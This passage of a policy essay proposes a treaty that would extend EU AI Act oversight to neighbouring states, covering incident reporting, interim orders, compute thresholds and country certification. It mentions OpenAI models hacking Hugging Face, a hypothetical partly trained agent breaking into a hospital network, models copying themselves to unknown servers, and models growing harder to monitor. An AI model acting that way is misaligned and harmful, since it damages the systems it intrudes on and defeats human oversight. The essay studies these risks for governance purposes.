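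The trigger includes failed attempts because current laws tend to miss them. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others (2026) of the AI Act with SB 53, California's frontier AI law of 2025. Neither law requires reports of near misses, combines small related incidents into a larger one, or lets anyone escalate a case on the grounds that its harm would be irreversible. The clause covers near misses, and a shared database would help connect small incidents. For irreversible events, such as a model copying itself to an unknown server, two days is too long to wait, and the developer should have to telephone a duty officer at once.

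California has already had the kind of failure the clause is meant to prevent. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. One likely reason is that the law counts a loss of control as an incident only if someone is killed or injured. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it. Developers may therefore resist a wider reporting duty less than expected, especially if it also binds their competitors.

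### A 43-day training run in a neighbouring state

Suppose a company rents 20,000 chips in a country that has joined the treaty but not the EU. Each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so together they perform 8 × 10^18 a second. The company wants to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the AI Act's threshold. Training will take a little over 43 days. The company will use the model only for its own research and has no customers in the EU.

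| Day | Event | Under the AI Act alone | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Training starts | No clear duty | Developer has two weeks to notify |
| 2 | Customer passes a million chip-hours | No duty | Operator has three days to report |
| 14 | Run is about to pass 10^25 operations | No clear duty | Developer's notice is due |
| 20 | Testers could examine a partly trained version | No clear right of access | Testers find that it is good at hacking |
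| 30 | Model enters a hospital network in the EU | Hospital tells its national cybersecurity agency | The same, and the developer has two days to report |
| 32 | | The AI Office may know nothing | The AI Office and the hospital's country have the report |
| 34 | | | An interim order could take effect |
| 43 | Planned end of training | Run ends | Run ends, unless the authority has stopped it |

After testing the model, the authority's experts ask the company to keep it off the internet. On day 30, engineers try out the partly trained model as an agent, and a setup mistake gives it internet access. It finds a weak password and gets into the hospital's network. To the hospital, this looks like an ordinary intrusion. Without the treaty, perhaps nobody outside the company would connect the intrusion to a training run in another country.

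The treaty's reports solve this problem if the developer is honest. If it isn't, the AI Office can at least learn from the operator's report which nearby companies are training large models and could have built such an agent.

#### A government that does nothing

Now suppose the country's government wants to protect its only AI company and refuses to act. Under the Energy Community's procedure, a monitoring body that sent an Opening Letter on day 32 would have to give the government two months to reply, until about day 93, which is seven weeks after the run would have ended. A Reasoned Opinion would add two more months, to about day 154, and a hearing and a ministers' meeting would still have to follow. In the case over Serbia's border with Kosovo, 524 days passed between the Secretariat's request and the ministers' ruling, enough time for the same 20,000 chips to complete twelve such runs.

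Interim measures under the Energy Community's rules would be faster, but they come from government representatives. In this example, a measure addressed to the government would also presumably have little effect.

Interim powers over the company would change more. Once the AI Office had the incident report, it could send the treaty authority a draft order on day 33, and the authority could adopt it on day 34. The EFTA Surveillance Authority took about as long over short selling in March 2020. The order would bind the developer and the data centre operator directly. It could require them to:

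- preserve all logs;
- disconnect the model from the internet and stop testing it as an agent;
- suspend the training run for up to 14 days, if the first two steps were not enough.

Disconnecting the model would probably matter more than suspending the run. By day 34 the company would have done 78% of the planned training, and the version that broke into the hospital would already exist.

A mistaken suspension is also expensive. At two dollars per chip-hour, 20,000 idle chips cost $960,000 a day, or about $13 million over two weeks. The developer should therefore be able to get a court hearing within days, though the order would stay in force until the court decided.

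None of this works if the government also stops its police and courts from enforcing the order. The operator might still obey, since it probably has other customers in the EU and the treaty could exclude it from public contracts there. But a government determined to let the run finish can do so. The treaty's main benefit is then that everyone else knows about the run after a month and can protect their own networks.

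### What the EU could offer in return

The EU has no obvious benefit to offer a neighbour in return for accepting these duties, since a Swiss company that follows the AI Act can already sell in the EU.

The treaty could make selling in the Union a little easier. Companies in member countries would no longer need a representative there, and one set of tests would serve every authority. These savings are too small to persuade a reluctant parliament.

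Access to the EU's public AI computers would interest poorer neighbours more, but the EU can't offer much. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. Even so, a few thousand chips might matter a great deal to universities in Moldova.

Early access to frontier models for cyber defence may be worth more. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* reports that the Commission adopted a plan on 7 July 2026 with nine measures on model evaluation, access to frontier systems and security vulnerabilities, amid concern that Europe's access depends entirely on foreign powers. The EU would first have to obtain early access for itself, but if it negotiates this with American companies, it could ask them to include treaty members. Members' agencies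 could then look for weaknesses in hospitals and power grids before attackers did.

Suspending a country's access to computers or models would be much less dangerous than cutting it off from incident reports. The reward will have to differ between countries. Norway needs none because it already wants the Act, while Britain would probably care most about having a say in how to test models.

### Companies matter more than countries

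A critic could object that the treaty regulates the wrong parties. A handful of American and Chinese companies build the leading models and decide how to train and test them. The computing figures support this objection. If the United States, China and the EU have 95% of the world's AI computing power, the EU's neighbours share the remaining 5% with Japan, India, the Gulf states and everyone else.

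A company's promise cannot replace a state's legal power. Anthropic can invite evaluators into its offices and Google can publish its incidents, but neither can give an inspector the right to enter a data centre that belongs to somebody else. The treaty would also cover small developers that have promised nothing. Still, the objection is largely right about the present, because for the next few years the treaty would cover few of the most capable models unless Britain joined or American companies trained more of them in places like Narvik.

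### Rules and thresholds that go out of date

A treaty takes years to negotiate and longer to amend, while AI changes every few months. Fixed numbers in the treaty text would become outdated fastest. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A team that can examine five models a year could cover only a small share of them.

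The threshold may also miss some dangerous models, because developers need less and less compute for the same capability. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high.

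This is a serious problem for laws with a higher threshold. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models would not qualify. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers many of them, but Kaplan said that many had used considerably less than 10^26.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this very bad news for international agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. By Nesov's own rough guess, methods that became available in 2026 make the same compute go about three times as far, and a model as capable as Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 operations.

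In the example, if methods became three times as efficient, the company would need 10^25 operations and about 14 days instead of 43. After another threefold improvement, it would need a third of the EU's threshold and less than five days. The developer would then no longer have to notify anyone. The operator would still have to report the run, because it would use 2.3 million chip-hours, but the report might arrive after the training was over.

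Compute thresholds are still useful as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use them to decide which models to examine, not which precautions to require, and should update them and add other measures. Authorities can estimate a model's training compute before the model exists, but they can't test its capabilities until afterwards. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

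One possible addition is pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies set common limits based partly on loss, and not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without changing its loss. Regulators also couldn't compare two companies' figures unless both had measured loss on the same text.

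The treaty should therefore allow several ways for a model to qualify. The AI Office can already designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, and the neighbours' authority could have the same power. The numbers should go in an annex that a technical committee reviews every six months. A change could take effect after 60 days unless a party objected, which is much faster than the EEA's procedure. Some parliaments would dislike this, but the committee could change only the numbers. Any new kind of duty would still need parliamentary consent.

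### Staff and secure access

Specialists are scarce even at the AI Office, so the neighbours would do better to share one team of testers than to build one each. Twenty evaluators at €200,000 a year would cost €4 million a year, while the 43-day run in the example would cost more than $40 million in chip rental alone. Governments can afford the salaries, but it is harder to find people who can test a frontier model and are willing to work for a regulator. The treaty authority would probably have to borrow staff from the AI Office or Britain's AI Security Institute.

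The other difficulty is secrecy, because a stolen copy of a model's weights is worth a great deal and each new person with access adds some risk. Testers could work on the developer's own machines and take away only their results. This limits what they can check, because the company controls the machines, but they could ask for surprise inspections when something looked wrong. The AI Office is still learning how to check models. According to Uuk, in November it was asking developers about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. A treaty signed today would commit the neighbours to methods that nobody has fully worked out.

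### Certifying whole countries instead

In 2023, Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. The organization would check whether each country supervised AI according to common standards, and certify the country rather than its companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. The proposal borrows from international bodies for aviation, shipping and combating money laundering, which assess how well governments supervise their industries.

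Certification has two clear advantages over a treaty community. Countries could keep their own laws as long as they met the standard, so Britain wouldn't have to adopt the AI Act. Countries would also have a reason to comply, because failing would lose them trade, whereas the bloc would have to find something to offer the members of a treaty community.

The import ban looks much harder to apply now than in 2023. Companies use AI to write software, design products and answer customers, so almost any import may have been made with its help. If the United States refused certification, the EU would have to ban a large part of its American imports or admit that the threat was empty. The export ban is more credible, because only a few companies make advanced chips. Belfield relies on it in his proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement, which would be modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty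 and build on existing export controls. But the EU doesn't control the supply of those chips, so it could not enforce the agreement alone.

Certification is also too slow and too blunt for an emergency. In the 43-day example, an inspection team might withdraw the country's certificate months later, and the loss of trade would hurt farmers and carmakers who had nothing to do with the model. An order under the treaty would reach the developer and its data centre within days.

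Both designs depend on someone checking what happens inside data centres, and recent proposals cover this in more detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a central technical body, under an executive council, to maintain and clarify limits on AI. It contrasts this with the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, in which each side did its own checking. A shared body is clearly better for the EU's neighbours, since Moldova could never inspect Norwegian data centres itself.

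The EU could also combine the two designs by certifying countries that apply the treaty's three clauses and giving their companies simpler access to its market, much as it checks a neighbour's electricity laws before coupling the two markets. A country outside the treaty, such as Britain, could apply for the same status if it had equivalent rules and admitted joint inspectors. It would keep its own law, and the EU could still withdraw the simpler access.
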